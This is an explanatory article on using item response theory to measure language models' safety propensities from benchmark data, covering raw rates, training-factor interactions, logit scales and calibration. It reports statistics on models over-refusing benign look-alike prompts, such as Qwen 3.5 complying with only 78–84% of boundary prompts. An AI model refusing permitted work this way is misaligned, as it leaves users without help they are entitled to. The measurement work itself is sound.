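# Item response theory and latent-trait scales for alignment evaluation data

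## Per-prompt safety results, raw rates and interactions between training factors

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that explain each answer on a test by a hidden trait of the respondent and by properties of the question, such as its difficulty. Psychometricians developed it for exams and questionnaires that people take. Over the past decade researchers have applied it to machine learning, and recently to tests of whether large language models behave safely, where the language model is the respondent and each prompt is a question.

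The percentage of safe replies depends on both how cautious a model is and how provocative the prompts are, and IRT offers a way to measure the two separately. It also replaces the percentage, which is bounded at 0 and 100, with an unbounded scale. This matters for comparing training methods because researchers often want to know whether two methods reinforce each other or duplicate each other's effect, and the answer can depend on the scale they use.

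### The response table and the raw rate

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Researchers send every prompt to every model, and a judge gives each reply a 1 if the benchmark counts it as safe and a 0 otherwise. The judge is usually a search for stock refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a second language model with grading instructions. Each prompt, together with its scoring rule, is called an *item*. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item.

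Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, assembled what they believe is the largest table of this kind to be analysed psychometrically. It covers 5,255 items from eight benchmarks and 192 chat models, from small open ones with a billion parameters to proprietary systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. They collected one reply per model and item at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word. Only 169 of the models had responses on all eight benchmarks, and 134 had a valid score on every item that the researchers kept. They also dropped items on which all models scored the same, because those items can't show differences between models.

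Most of the items belong to one of three types:

- *Harmful requests.* The prompt asks for something like instructions for building a bomb, and a refusal earns the 1. HarmBench is a benchmark of this type.
- *Benign requests that look harmful.* A user asks how to kill a process that has frozen on a computer. Here the helpful answer earns the 1, and a refusal counts as a failure (the field calls it over-refusal). OR-Bench-Hard collects such prompts.
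- *Truthfulness.* The prompt invites a popular misconception, for instance that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and a true answer earns the 1. The standard benchmark is TruthfulQA.

So a 1 does not always mean a refusal. It means the reply that the benchmark rewards.

The *raw rate* is the average of a row, or the share of items on which the model's reply scored 1. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, lay out their data for six benchmarks in the same way and call the row average the safety score. A toy table with invented entries shows how much the averaging throws away:

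| | Harmful request 1 | Harmful request 2 | Benign look-alike 1 | Benign look-alike 2 | Raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Model Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Model R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

Model P refuses everything and model Q answers everything, yet their raw rates are equal. The same problem occurs in real evaluations. *SSP-Bench* (2026), an evaluation framework for safety, security and privacy, found a rank correlation of 0.84 between how safely models handled harmful prompts and how often they refused benign ones. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of the benign boundary prompts. It is therefore safer to compute the raw rate within one type of item.

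A raw refusal rate depends on the mix of prompts. If one model refuses 90% of blunt requests for bomb recipes and another refuses 90% of cleverly disguised ones, they have the same raw rate, but few people would call them equally cautious.

The rate is meant to reflect a *propensity*, a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a *capability*, which is what a model is able to do. A model that refuses to explain the synthesis of a nerve agent may still be able to explain it, so the refusal is evidence about its propensity, whereas a wrong answer in a chemistry exam is evidence about its capability.

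The field's terminology blurs this distinction because IRT developed around exams, and many papers still call the hidden trait "ability" when the items are harmful requests. Some benchmarks blur it too. WMDP, which Spagliardi and colleagues include, has multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons and counts a correct answer as unsafe, so a model can earn a high safety score because it doesn't know the answers.

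### Two training factors and their interaction

Suppose a developer is considering two changes to a model's training. Factor A adds examples of good refusals to the fine-tuning data. Factor B adds a round of preference training, in which the model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the safer one. In a *factorial training experiment*, the developer trains one model with each combination of the factors. Two factors, each absent or present, require four models, and this is called a 2 × 2 design.

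Medicine has used this layout for a long time, with patients who receive drug A, drug B, both or neither. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write the four response rates as p₀₀ for neither treatment, p₁₀ for A alone, p₀₁ for B alone and p₁₁ for both. The same notation serves for the raw rates of four language models. With invented figures for a benchmark of harmful requests:

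| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | p₀₀ = 40% | p₀₁ = 55% |
| A present | p₁₀ = 50% | p₁₁ = ? |

Alone, factor A gains 10 percentage points and factor B gains 15. If the gains simply add up, the model with both factors should reach 65%. The *interaction* is the distance between the rate this model actually reaches and that sum:

interaction = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

The baseline has a plus sign because both one-factor cells include it, so subtracting both cells removes it one time too many. Regrouping the terms gives (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀), which is the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent. The same regrouping works with A and B swapped. Epidemiologists call this quantity the interaction contrast, as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*.

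Three possible values for the missing cell lead to three different conclusions:

| Rate with both factors | Effect of A without B | Effect of A with B | Interaction | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | +10 | +2 | −8 | largely redundant |
| 65% | +10 | +10 | 0 | independent |
| 80% | +10 | +25 | +15 | mutually reinforcing |

These readings have practical consequences. If the factors are redundant, the developer can drop the more expensive one and lose little. If they are independent, a team can tune each by itself and trust that the gains will survive the combination. Reinforcing factors are the awkward case for anyone who tests one change at a time, since each looks modest alone and only the fourth model reveals what they do together. (A sufficiently negative interaction would mean something worse than redundancy. Had the fourth model come out at 50%, adding A to B would have done harm.)

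Most people who run factorial experiments are more interested in efficiency than in interactions. Walter and Belo cite a review of 44 factorial clinical trials with a yes-or-no outcome, of which 82% chose the design mainly for efficiency, because every patient contributes to the estimated effects of both treatments. Only 18% set out mainly to study the interaction. Trials often have too few patients to detect an interaction, because its estimate is noisier than that of an average effect. In a two-by-two design, the average effect of a factor is half the sum of two differences, while the interaction is one difference minus the other, with no halving. If the four cells have equal and independent noise, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect. This imprecision is a separate problem from the choice of scale.

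*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examined a possible interaction between two training factors: the discussion of AI in the text from which a model first learns language, and post-training, the later stage in which developers shape the model into a safe and helpful assistant. The researchers tested whether post-training would remove the influence of the earlier text. They took four variants of a model that differed in the first factor and gave them identical post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and then preference training on 270,000 pairs, including 26,000 about safety. After post-training, the models that had learned from positive discourse about AI were still more aligned than the baselines.

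That result shows that the first factor still has an effect when the second is present. Testing for an interaction also requires comparing the size of that effect before and after post-training. If the gap between two variants narrowed from 20 points to 3 during post-training, post-training may have overwritten most of what the earlier text had taught, or it may have pushed both variants so close to 100% that a 20-point gap was no longer possible.

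### Ceilings, floors and the logit

The second explanation is a *ceiling effect*, in which differences between models shrink as rates approach 100% because the rates have little room left to rise. The same effect near 0% is called a *floor effect*. Which of the two appears depends partly on which outcome is counted, since a refusal rate close to 0% on benign prompts is equivalent to an answer rate close to 100%.

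Well-trained models often score near these limits. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, a set of adversarial dialogues written by people, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models scored above 95%. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless response rates of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for its predecessor on requests that violate the company's rules. A later commentary on the LessWrong forum, *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, calls that evaluation saturated, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 99.78%. It reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1.

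Not every test has scores bunched near the ceiling. Three of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied, including the large AIR-Bench 2024, had no model above 95%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused benign requests but, when working as an agent without the company's extra safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A ceiling depends on both the models and the items, so a harder set of prompts can remove it.

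Near a ceiling, percentage points are a poor guide to the size of a change. An increase in harmless replies from 97.27% to 98.76% is only about 1.5 points, but it reduces the share of replies that were not harmless by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

The *odds* capture this better. They are the rate of safe replies divided by the rate of unsafe ones, p/(1−p), so a model with a safe rate of 95% has odds of 19, or 19 safe replies for each unsafe one. The *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)).

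| Raw rate | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.9 |

The first step in the table, from 50% to 73%, covers 23 percentage points and one logit, while the last covers less than one percentage point and 2.3 logits. Below 50% the logit is negative and mirrors the upper half, so 12% corresponds to −2.0. The logit has no highest or lowest value, so a rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit. On this scale the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 is 0.8 logits, the same distance as from 50% to 69%.

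The formula for an interaction on the logit scale is the same as before, but with the logits of the four rates in place of the rates themselves. Using logits hardly matters when the rates are in the middle of the range. For example, the independent case above, with rates of 40%, 50%, 55% and 65%, has an interaction of zero in percentage points and about 0.01 in logits.

Higher up, the two scales part company. Take a baseline of 88% and a rate of 95% with either factor alone. The separate gains would add up to 102%, which no model can reach, so the interaction in raw rates must come out negative however the two factors work on the model. Walter and Belo state the general point for clinical trials: the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. (Between percentage points and logits there are two exceptions. The interaction is zero on both scales if one of the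 factors has no effect at all, and also if the rates lie symmetrically around 50%, as 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% do.)

Item response models apply this idea to single items. The most common one in this literature, the two-parameter logistic model, gives each item its own curve and each language model a position on an unbounded latent trait, measured in logits in the simplest case. When two safety interventions look redundant at 98%, the interaction may come from training or from the bounds of the percentage scale, and it is an open question whether moving to the latent scale can distinguish the two. A rescaling that can remove a spurious interaction can in principle also remove a real one, or create one where the raw rates had none.

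## How an item response model separates prompt difficulty from model propensity

A raw rate can't distinguish a cautious model from an easy test, so item response models attach numbers to both. The *two-parameter logistic model* (2PL), which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Spagliardi and colleagues both apply to safety benchmarks, sets the chance of a safe reply to

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

Theta (θ) is the language model's latent trait, its position on an unobserved scale where higher values mean a stronger tendency to give the reply that the benchmark rewards. Each prompt has a difficulty b and a positive discrimination a. The probability of a safe reply is P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Because the logistic function is the inverse of the logit, the equation can also be written as logit P(safe) = a(θ − b).

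### From trait and difficulty to a probability

Suppose a model with θ = 1 receives three prompts, all with a discrimination of 1. The values are invented:

| Prompt | b | θ − b | Chance of a safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request for a bomb recipe | −2 | 3 | 95% |
| The same request inside a short story | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| The same request posed as a safety inspector's checklist | 2 | −1 | 27% |

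A difficult prompt is one to which even fairly cautious models give unsafe replies. Its difficulty b is the trait level θ at which a model has a 50% chance of replying safely, so a model with θ above b will usually reply safely.

Now hold the prompt fixed and vary the model. The short-story prompt has b = 0. The second column gives the chances with its discrimination of 1, and the third shows how they would change if the discrimination were 3:

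| Model's θ | a = 1 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |

The curve is steepest at θ = b, where its slope is a/4. At that point, the chance of a safe reply rises at a rate of 25 percentage points per unit of θ if a = 1, and 75 if a = 3. A prompt with a = 0 would give every model a 50% chance of a safe reply, so it would provide no information about any of them.

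The *Rasch model*, also called 1PL, is the special case in which all prompts have the same discrimination. If we choose the unit of the scale so that a = 1, the equation becomes logit P(safe) = θ − b. The difference between two models' logits on the same prompt is then θ₁ − θ₂, which is the same for every prompt because b cancels. This separates prompt from model more cleanly than the 2PL, where the difference is a(θ₁ − θ₂) and the models' logits are therefore further apart on prompts with higher discrimination.

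When prompts differ in discrimination, which of two prompts is harder can depend on the model. Suppose one prompt has a = 3 and b = 0, and another has a = 1 and b = 0.5. A model at θ = 1 has a 95% chance of giving a safe reply to the first and a 62% chance for the second. For a model at θ = −1, the chances are 5% and 18%, so the first prompt is now the harder one. This can't happen under the Rasch model, because its curves never cross.

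In practice researchers know none of these values. They have the table of zeros and ones, and they look for the traits, difficulties and discriminations that make the table most probable. The principle is easiest to see for one model when the prompts' values are already known. If a model replies safely to the blunt request and the short story but not to the inspector's checklist, the probability of that pattern is P₁ × P₂ × (1 − P₃). At θ = 0 this comes to 0.39, at θ = 1 to 0.51 and at θ = 2 to 0.43, and the peak is near θ = 1.1. (Three replies are of course far too few for a usable estimate.)

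At the peak of the likelihood, the sum of the predicted chances equals the number of safe replies. When discriminations differ, both sides of this equation weight each prompt by its discrimination, a. A safe reply to a prompt with a = 3 therefore counts three times as much as a safe reply to one with a = 1. Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, point out that summing correct answers is also a measurement model, one in which every item contributes equally. Averaging a row of safety scores therefore also assumes that every prompt should count equally, though people rarely state this assumption.

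### One trait, rising curves and independent replies

Perrett and Kanopka list the three assumptions behind the 2PL: unidimensionality, monotonicity and local independence.

*Unidimensionality* means that a single trait governs replies to all the prompts. Two models with the same θ should then have the same chance of replying safely to any given prompt, no matter who built them. This assumption is less plausible for a benchmark that combines requests for weapons with requests to reproduce copyrighted lyrics.

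*Monotonicity* means that the chance of a safe reply only ever rises with the trait. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues argue that this suits capabilities but not propensities, because a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. An agent that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Their alternative to the 2PL multiplies a rising logistic curve by a falling one, which produces a hill with a lower and an upper limit:

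P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_lower)) · σ(a(b_upper − θ))

The factor A scales the peak of the hill to 1. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve becomes flat and the formula reduces to the 2PL.

The rising curve is defensible for a benchmark of only harmful requests, because the scoring never penalises a model for excess caution. For harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the curve falls, because a more cautious model gives fewer rewarded replies. A benchmark that mixed the two would need both rising and falling curves, but the 2PL with its positive discriminations allows only rising ones.

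*Local independence* means that once θ is known, the reply to one prompt contains no further information about the reply to another. The fitting procedure assumes this when it multiplies probabilities across prompts. If a benchmark contains ten near-copies of one request, the procedure counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence, though they may be worth little more than one, and the trait estimate looks more precise than it is. A judge can also violate local independence, for example if it searches for stock refusal phrases and misreads one model's habitual wording on every prompt.

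The models in the table are not independent of each other either. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) note in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* that models from one developer share training pipelines, so they don't count as separate examinees the way people sitting an exam do.

### A common scale for models that answered different prompts

Only the difference θ − b enters the equation, so θ and b share a unit, and a model can be 1.5 units above a prompt. The zero point is arbitrary because adding 10 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities the same. The unit is arbitrary too, since doubling every θ and b while halving every discrimination also changes nothing. Researchers set both by convention, usually so that the models' θs have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. When the discrimination is 1, one unit is one logit.

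The common scale matters most when models have answered different prompts. Imagine a benchmark with 500 prompts, 100 at each of five difficulty levels from −2 to 2, that fit the Rasch model. Model S has θ = 1 and model T has θ = 0, so S is the more cautious one. An evaluator with a limited budget ran S on the three harder levels and T on the three easier ones. The expected numbers of safe replies per 100 prompts are:

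| Difficulty b | Model S (θ = 1) | Model T (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | not run | 88 |
| −1 | not run | 73 |
| 0 | 73 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | not run |
| 2 | 27 | not run |
| Raw rate on the prompts it answered | 50% | 70% |

T looks safer than S by 20 points on raw rates, but if both models had answered all 500 prompts, S would have scored 67% and T 50%. The item response model ranks them correctly because it accounts for the difficulty of the prompts each model answered. S scored 50% on prompts of difficulty 0, 1 and 2, which gives an estimated θ of 1. T scored 70% on prompts of difficulty −2, −1 and 0, which gives an estimated θ of 0.

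The fitting procedure skips the empty cells and multiplies probabilities over the rest. This works because the model has far fewer parameters than the table has cells. Under the Rasch model, 80 traits and 400 difficulties determine all 32,000 probabilities. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) connects recovering such tables from incomplete observations to matrix completion, the general technique for filling in a table with a simple underlying pattern.

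The two halves can be placed on the same scale only if something links them, which in the example is the 100 prompts at difficulty 0 that both models answered. Without those prompts, or other models that had answered prompts from both halves, the data could not distinguish a cautious model on hard prompts from a careless one on easy prompts, because shifting all the values in one half by any constant would fit the data equally well.

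An evaluator can skip the easy prompts for a model without biasing the estimate of θ, because the prompt difficulties account for the omission. Missing replies do bias the estimate if whether they are missing depends on their content. Suppose a provider's filter returned an empty message on exactly the prompts that a model would have answered unsafely, and the evaluator dropped the empty messages. The estimate of θ would then be too high, and no item response model could detect the error from the remaining replies.

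Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that difficulties and discriminations depend on the set of models used to estimate them and are not intrinsic properties of the prompts. One way to avoid this dependence is to derive the prompts' positions from their content. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each item and use a written rubric to place its limits on a scale from −3 to 3, without reference to other models' responses. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a generic set of propensities for that approach, so that profiles from different tasks would be comparable. The safety studies below estimate difficulty from the models' replies instead.

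### Simulations with sparse, biased data

In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) measured how badly averaging can misrank systems when coverage is uneven. Kang used the 2PL to simulate successes and failures for systems with known traits on items with known difficulties, then deleted part of the table. Kang then compared each method's ranking with the true one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

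Four scenarios imitate real evaluation settings. In the three with gaps he planted a weak system that faced only easy items and an excellent one that faced mainly hard items:

| Scenario | Share of table filled | Range of difficulty | Averaging | 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.6 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.5 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 60% | 2.5 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
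| Cybersecurity products | 67% | 3.5 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

In the drug trials, the weak drug ranked ninth of ten by true effect but sixth by average result, because only hospitals with mild cases had tested it.

Kang then ran 150 combinations of sparsity and difficulty range, with ten systems, ten items and 100 trials for each system-item pair that had data. When the missing entries depended on item difficulty, the accuracy of averaging fell as low as 0.24, with 70% of the table missing and the widest range of difficulty. When 70% was missing at random, the lowest accuracy was 0.77. The 2PL's accuracy never fell below 0.993 when missingness depended on difficulty. Missing data alone therefore reduces the accuracy of averaging moderately, and most of the loss comes from a link between which items a system faced and how hard they were.

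Kang acknowledges that these results favour the 2PL because it generated the data. They show that averaging fails even when the data fit the 2PL's assumptions, but leave open whether safety data fit them. Kang's systems had 100 to 1,000 trials on each of a handful of items, whereas a safety table typically has one reply per prompt and hundreds of prompts. His fits also required at least two items per system and three systems per item.

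### The two studies of safety benchmarks

Item response models were first developed for human test-takers. Georg Rasch published his model in 1960, and Allan Birnbaum published the two-parameter version in 1968. Machine-learning researchers have used these models since at least 2016, mostly on capability benchmarks, where projects such as tinyBenchmarks and metabench have cut leaderboards to 1–3% of their items. Two studies in 2026 applied the method to safety.

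Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate 2PL to each of their eight benchmarks, giving each language model eight trait estimates. They removed items without usable variation, which left 5,067 of the 5,255. The number remaining per benchmark ranged from 200 in Health-ORSC, a test of health-related prompts, to 1,318 in OR-Bench-Hard. Because the fits are separate, a high θ can mean a strong tendency to refuse on HarmBench and a strong tendency to answer on OR-Bench-Hard. They chose the 2PL over the Rasch model because item discriminations varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark.

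Spagliardi and colleagues also fitted a separate 2PL model to each of six benchmarks. For four of them, they took scores from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and counted a reply as safe only if the judge had placed it in the highest safety category. They ran the other two, which are multiple-choice, themselves on 29 models for about $100.

| Benchmark | Models | Items |
|---|---|---|
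| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 |

Their trait estimates put the models in nearly the same order as the raw rates, with rank correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. To check the prompts, they averaged each prompt's predicted chance of a safe reply across all models and compared that average with the share of models that actually replied safely. The typical error ranged from 0.008 on Anthropic Red Team to 0.038 on WMDP.

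That second check is weak evidence that the 2PL describes the replies well, because small errors are close to guaranteed whether or not it does. Each prompt has its own difficulty, and an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit sets that difficulty to the value where the average prediction equals the observed share. Spagliardi and colleagues describe the check as an in-sample check of fit recovery, not a test on new data.

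A harder test of an item response model is to predict replies that were hidden when it was fitted. Stewart and colleagues ran this test on HELM Safety's HarmBench scores for 81 models and 398 prompts, hiding a fifth of the table at a time. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the reply that occurred. The 2PL with a single trait scored 0.470, which corresponds to a typical probability of 63%. The Rasch model did better, at 0.330 (72%), and a model with separate traits for three kinds of prompt did better still, at 0.258 (77%). Always predicting the overall pass rate of 67% would give about 53%.

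The Rasch model beat the 2PL by a surprisingly large margin, probably because the estimation procedure didn't reach a good solution for the 2PL. The fit statistics that Stewart and colleagues report imply that the 2PL did worse even on the replies it was fitted to, which overfitting would not explain. The 2PL contains the Rasch model as a special case, so at its best fit it can't do worse on those replies. The result therefore probably reflects the software settings and priors more than the 2PL equation. Spagliardi and colleagues used the same software library on largely the same data, and their in-sample check would not necessarily have revealed such a problem.

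Adaptive testing provides better evidence for the common scale. A program picks each next prompt to suit the model's current trait estimate, favouring prompts with high discrimination and a difficulty near that estimate. Because different models answer different prompts and every model fails a good share of them, raw rates are nearly useless for comparing models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the prompts on three quarters of their models and tested the rest. Estimates from about ten adaptively chosen prompts correlated with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard at 0.92 to 0.94. On AIR-Bench, Spagliardi and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.91 with six adaptive prompts, against 0.73 for raw rates on six random ones.

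### The same order with different spacing

When every model has answered every prompt, an item response model changes the ranking by raw safe-reply rate very little. The Rasch model does not change it at all, because its estimate of θ depends only on the number of safe replies. The 2PL weights replies by each prompt's discrimination, so it can swap models whose raw rates are close, but over hundreds of prompts the weighted and unweighted sums tend to give similar rankings.

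On 38 random AIR-Bench prompts, model rankings by raw rate and by θ both correlated at 0.93 with the full-benchmark order. On 260 random prompts from Anthropic Red Team, raw rates did slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.91, but this comparison favored them because the reference order was itself based on raw rates.

The distances between models change much more. Take the three invented prompts from the start of this section, with difficulties −2, 0 and 2, and compute the expected raw rate for models spaced one unit apart:

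| θ | Expected raw rate | Gain over the previous row | Logit of the raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | | 0.0 |
| 1 | 65.1% | 15.1 points | 0.6 |
| 2 | 78.8% | 13.7 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 89.2% | 10.5 points | 2.1 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 6.1 points | 3.0 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 2.8 points | 4.0 |

As the raw rate nears its ceiling, the gain from each equal step in θ falls from 15 points to 3. The last column shows that the logit of the raw rate cannot replace θ when prompts differ in difficulty. The logit rises by only 0.6 from θ = 0 to θ = 1, but by almost 1 from θ = 4 to θ = 5. The first increase is smaller because the easy and hard prompts gain only 7 and 15 points, while the middle one gains 23.

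In the Anthropic Red Team data, trait estimates for the 67 models above 95% range from 1.19 to 6.06, though the highest estimates depend on very few unsafe replies.

An interaction compares distances between models, and two scales can rank four models in the same order even if those distances are equal on one scale and unequal on the other. Near-perfect rank agreement between the latent scale and the raw rates is therefore not evidence that an interaction would be the same on both, or that the latent distances are correct.

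## Calibrating the scale with few models and many prompts

The latent distances between language models depend on the difficulties and discriminations of the prompts. Researchers estimate these values from the replies of a set of models, a step called *calibration*. Exam boards usually calibrate a modest number of questions on many students, but safety researchers have thousands of prompts and at most a few hundred models.

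### From a table of scores to a trait estimate

The first step is to fix the scale's arbitrary origin and unit. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe doing this by constraining either the item parameters or the traits of a reference group of respondents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume a standard normal distribution for the traits, which makes one unit roughly one standard deviation among the models they calibrated on.

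The choice of origin doesn't affect an interaction, because adding a constant to all four traits leaves θ₁₁ − θ₁₀ − θ₀₁ + θ₀₀ unchanged. Calibrating on a more varied set of models makes the unit wider and therefore every interaction numerically smaller, but it can't change an interaction's sign or make a nonzero interaction zero.

Priors, the distributions that describe which parameter values are plausible before the data come in, can also shift the origin. Spagliardi and colleagues gave both traits and difficulties a standard normal prior, yet on Anthropic Red Team 67 of their 77 models have traits above 1.19. This is likely because the benchmark has 1,000 difficulties and only 77 traits, so keeping the difficulties near 0 and making the traits high fits the priors better than the reverse. A θ of 3 in one study therefore can't be compared with a θ of 3 in another.

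The next step is to estimate the item parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use *marginal maximum likelihood*, which looks for the difficulties and discriminations that maximise

L(a, b) = ∏ₘ ∫ [ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xₘⱼ · (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xₘⱼ) ] φ(θ) dθ

xₘⱼ is the score of language model m on prompt j, Pⱼ(θ) is the prompt's 2PL curve, and φ is the standard normal density. The bracketed term is the probability of one model's whole row of scores if its trait were θ. The integral averages that probability over all possible trait values, so the fit doesn't require estimating any model's trait first.

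Software usually finds the maximum by alternating between two calculations. It starts with rough guesses for each prompt's curve and calculates how probable each point on a grid of θ values is for each language model, given that model's replies. It then refits the curves to the grid points, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both calculations until the estimates settle.

With the item parameters fixed, the last step is to estimate each model's trait. The usual estimate is the *posterior mode*, the peak of the likelihood multiplied by the normal prior. For a standard normal prior, the peak is where

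Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) = θ

Without the prior, the right-hand side would be 0. If a model replies safely to all but the hardest of the three invented prompts used earlier, with difficulties −2, 0 and 2, the likelihood alone peaks at θ = 1.1, but the posterior mode is only 0.3. With 100 prompts at each difficulty and the same pattern, the posterior mode would be 1.08, because 300 replies outweigh the prior.

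The standard error of the estimate is 1/√(1 + Σ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)), which gives 0.83 for the three prompts and 0.15 for the 300. Takayama and Shimizu call this a fixed-item standard error because it is computed as if the item parameters were known exactly.

### Why more prompts don't improve the item parameters

In simulations with 25 to 1,000 respondents, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error of the item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, and the error of the traits with the square root of the number of items. Quadrupling the length of a benchmark therefore halves the error of each trait but barely reduces the error of the difficulties. Halving that error takes four times as many models.

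Psychometricians recommend at least 500 respondents for the 2PL (König, Spoden and Frey, 2022, *Robustness of the performance of the optimized hierarchical two-parameter logistic IRT model*). Capability benchmarks can meet that standard. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) calibrated on 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark. The safety calibrations used at most 192 models. The smallest sample was for SafetyBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues estimated two parameters for each of 11,435 items from 29 replies per item.

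Even these counts overstate the information, since 36 of the 192 models in the larger study belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 come from Mistral. Standard errors for item parameters assume independent respondents, so they come out too small when related models respond in similar ways. Large families also have more influence on the estimates, so a prompt that is hard for Qwen models will look hard for models in general.

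Well-trained models all reply safely to some prompts, and the difficulty of such a prompt has no finite estimate because the likelihood keeps rising as the difficulty goes to minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop these prompts, which is reasonable for comparing the models in their set. Dropping them is less suitable for a training experiment, where a baseline without safety training might fail a prompt that every finished chat model passes. That failure would be informative about the training, but the fitted scale would leave it out.

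### Prompts that split the models perfectly

Discrimination can also run off to infinity. Suppose six models have known traits of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the three lowest fail a prompt while the three highest pass it. With the difficulty at 0, the probability of exactly this pattern depends on the discrimination as follows:

| Discrimination a | Probability of the observed pattern |
|---|---|
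| 1 | 14% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 10 | 99% |
| 30 | almost 100% |

If every model above some trait level passes a prompt and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so maximum likelihood has no finite estimate of the slope. With thousands of prompts and few models, some prompts will split the models this way by chance.

A prior on the discrimination a prevents this. Spagliardi and colleagues use a log-normal prior, under which the logarithm of a is standard normal. Going from a = 3 to a = 10 in the example makes the replies 1.7 times as probable, but the prior density falls by a factor of 26. The product of the two is highest when a is slightly above 1.5. The prior also lowers the estimates for discriminations that really are high, and with six models it affects the estimates as much as the data do.

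König and colleagues give an example from a real university exam with 27 questions and 80 students. Marginal maximum likelihood estimated one question's discrimination at 49.0, with a standard error of 210, and gave no estimate for a question that every student answered correctly. Their alternative is a *hierarchical* model, which treats the item parameters as draws from a common distribution and estimates its mean and spread from the data. This model estimated the discrimination of the first of these questions at 3.15 and the difficulty of the second at −3.03.

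Less extreme inflation in discrimination estimates is harder to notice. *Estimability before accuracy* reports that, in simulations for classroom tests, the largest fitted discrimination averaged 5.77 with 40 examinees and 2.64 with 200, although no true value was above about 2.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested for this inflation in safety data. They split their models at random into two halves and fitted the 2PL to each half separately. They took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of it remained in the second, averaging over ten splits:

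| Benchmark | Kept without priors | Kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The calibration used a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept, −ab. Without these priors, an AdvBench prompt with an estimated discrimination of 5 in one half would typically have an estimate of 1.4 in the other. Some loss is inevitable because some of the top 25 prompts rank that high partly by chance. Each half also contains only half the models, so estimates from the full calibration should be more stable than these. However, random splitting puts models from the same family in both halves, which makes the agreement higher than it would be for models from a new developer.

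Inflated discriminations distort the traits as well as the choice of prompts, because a few overestimated weights can dominate θ.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of software. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted their models with the py-irt library, using a fast approximation called stochastic variational inference. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found py-irt substantially less accurate than the other methods it compared in synthetic tests. This supports the suspicion that software explains why the Rasch model beat the 2PL when Stewart and colleagues predicted hidden HarmBench scores.

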